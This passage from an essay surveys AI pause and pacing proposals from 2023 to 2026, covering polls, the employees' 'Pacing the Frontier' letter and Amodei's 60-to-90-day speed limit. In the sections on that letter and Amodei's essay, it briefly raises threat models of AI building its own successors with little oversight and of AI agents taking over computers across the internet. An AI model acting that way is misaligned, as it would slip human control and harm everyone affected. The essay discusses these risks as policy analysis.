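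The statement gave no way to gather evidence that a superintelligence was safe without building something close to one. Its first condition might make the ban permanent if read strictly, but if it were read loosely, a company could argue that its new model was not yet a superintelligence. The statement also had no compute threshold or other measure that a court could apply, so those details would have to come from proposals like MIRI's.

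Polls suggested that many people who never signed anything agreed. In July 2023 a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, an American group that favours stronger regulation, found that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development down and 8% wanted to speed it up. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published with its statement, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was provably safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Another 5% favoured fast, lightly regulated development. Both organisations wanted restrictions and chose the questions, but the margins are too wide for wording alone to explain them. The polls are weaker evidence that voters would accept the drawbacks of a halt, because respondents did not have to bear them.

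### Employees ask for the means to slow down

In June 2026, Anthropic became the first leading company to call for a mechanism that would allow a globally coordinated pause. It reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code for its internal software, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors with little human oversight. That month, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared legislators to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, and asked for binding rules modelled on those for aviation.

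"Pacing the Frontier" followed on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. In it, employees of leading AI companies warned that automated AI research might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace" such research. That day, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied a list of 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By early August, Willison gave the number as 1,324.

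Among them were Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. About 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies. Musk's AI company, by then part of SpaceX, was the most conspicuous absence.

The signatories were not asking for a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told *Fortune* that "they don’t want a pause" but wanted the option of slowing down later, with third-party support. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also stressed that the letter called for neither a stop nor a pause. Mowshowitz thought the new word "pace" was one of the letter's best choices, because people could sign without deciding whether it was time to slow down yet.

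| Statement | Request | Signatures | Heads of leading AI companies who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause Giant AI Experiments, March 2023 | A pause of at least six months on training anything stronger than GPT-4 | 31,810 | Only Musk |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Make the risk of extinction a global priority | Hundreds | Altman, Hassabis and Amodei |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban until superintelligence is safe and the public supports it | 134,015 | None by October 2025 |
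| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Tools for slowing down later | 1,324 employees by early August | Amodei |

Apart from Musk in 2023, the heads of leading companies signed only the statements that would not have required them to stop anything.

The employees disagreed about what should come next. Leo Gao of OpenAI thought humanity would survive only if companies and countries coordinated to slow down, because nobody was willing to stop alone. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thought that people might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, and that they should prepare for both. Another colleague wanted to gain time but promised to fight any permanent pause. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought having no plan for one would be negligent.

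Soares thought the letter was progress but too timid. He wrote that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once. He also objected to the idea that security measures and better oversight could contain a self-improving machine, and wanted the letter to say "stop". Mowshowitz preferred Soares's wording but thought it would have driven away many signatories. He was probably right, given how the company heads had responded to earlier statements.

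One of Mowshowitz's readers doubted that the letter would achieve much. Employees can pressure their own managers, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 when they demanded that the board bring Altman back, but the physicists who opposed nuclear weapons had little influence on governments. Another reader, who sometimes spoke to policymakers, found such letters very useful because officials who don't know what matters can use a clear public signal as cover for acting.

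The American government was already delaying AI in a different way. According to Nolan, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because of officials' concerns. These measures kept finished models from customers, but neither company had to stop training the next one. The employees were most afraid of AI speeding up research inside the companies, and that can continue while a model is unavailable to the public.

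### Amodei's speed limit

In September 2026 Amodei moved from preparing for a slowdown to asking for one. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must increase their models' capabilities more slowly. AI was now speeding up its own development, and he saw the Hugging Face breach as a warning to the whole industry. He feared that within six to twelve months, a group of AI agents with the same defects but greater ability could take over computers across the entire internet.

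Amodei proposed three steps. First, every leading company would give outside evaluators employee-level access so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments because competition law might forbid some agreements. Third, the United States and its allies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states, to the extent that it could be verified. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators this access.

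He said that pacing does not mean halting training. He also thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive people significantly. He compared slowing down to study their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers had much more to learn from current models. Mowshowitz quoted a commenter who had also changed his mind, because AI agents were now speeding up the best alignment researchers.

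The argument is persuasive about alignment experiments but leaves out the other uses of a pause. The 2023 letter had called for independent audits, regulators and a way to track computing power. Governments could have set up all of these without a more capable model to study, and Amodei was now asking for some of the same things. Three years of preparation would have made his plan much easier to carry out.

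Altman and Musk responded favourably to the essay, and *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) also counts Hassabis as a supporter. Sponsors of state AI laws had already asked the companies, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), to agree on a framework for pacing. But PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) found little urgency in Congress or the White House. On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord was voluntary and covered internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

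Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for a law, covering risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that the speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that Amodei suggested letting the government block training or releases.

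The wait would matter little if each generation of models took a year to build, but a great deal if AI shortened that to a few weeks. However fast its models worked, a company could complete at most four rounds of self-improvement a year with a 90-day wait, or six with a 60-day wait. This would limit acceleration without pausing development, because the company could keep using older models in the meantime.

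Anthropic also immediately adopted a weaker version. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, which would still allow 26 rounds a year. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. A six-week delay matters in a race this close, but it is about a quarter of the pause the 2023 letter requested.

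On the same day, OpenAI's leaders said that laboratories should prove their safety measures before building more capable systems, and Google DeepMind also called for strict limits. The reaction outside the industry was cooler. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

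The charge has some basis. Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and had just sold shares to the public, and large companies can afford audits and embedded evaluators more easily than new ones. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made a similar complaint about the September essay. He agreed that commercial competition made the risks worse and wanted AI development to slow down, but he objected to letting the winner of the race decide how to regulate it. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the morning of the November announcement, so investors did not seem to expect the plan to hurt the company, though the price had fallen the week before.

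On the other hand, a wait before using the newest model would most hurt the company with the best model, which could otherwise use it to extend its lead. A law could also exempt small developers, who have no frontier model to delay. Even if Amodei's motives were entirely selfish, legislators would still need to know whether the wait would make AI safer. Suspicion of his motives is a better reason to have someone else write the details than to reject the idea.

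Amodei is also the most powerful opponent of a pause among people who worry about AI. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He cited the danger of authoritarian states building powerful AI first, the benefits of the technology, and his belief that it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with him mainly about whether powerful AI can be built safely. Pacing is a reasonable plan if an extra year or two of alignment research would be enough, and a ban would then sacrifice a great deal for nothing. But if the problem needs thirty years, a 90-day wait between models would only delay the catastrophe somewhat.
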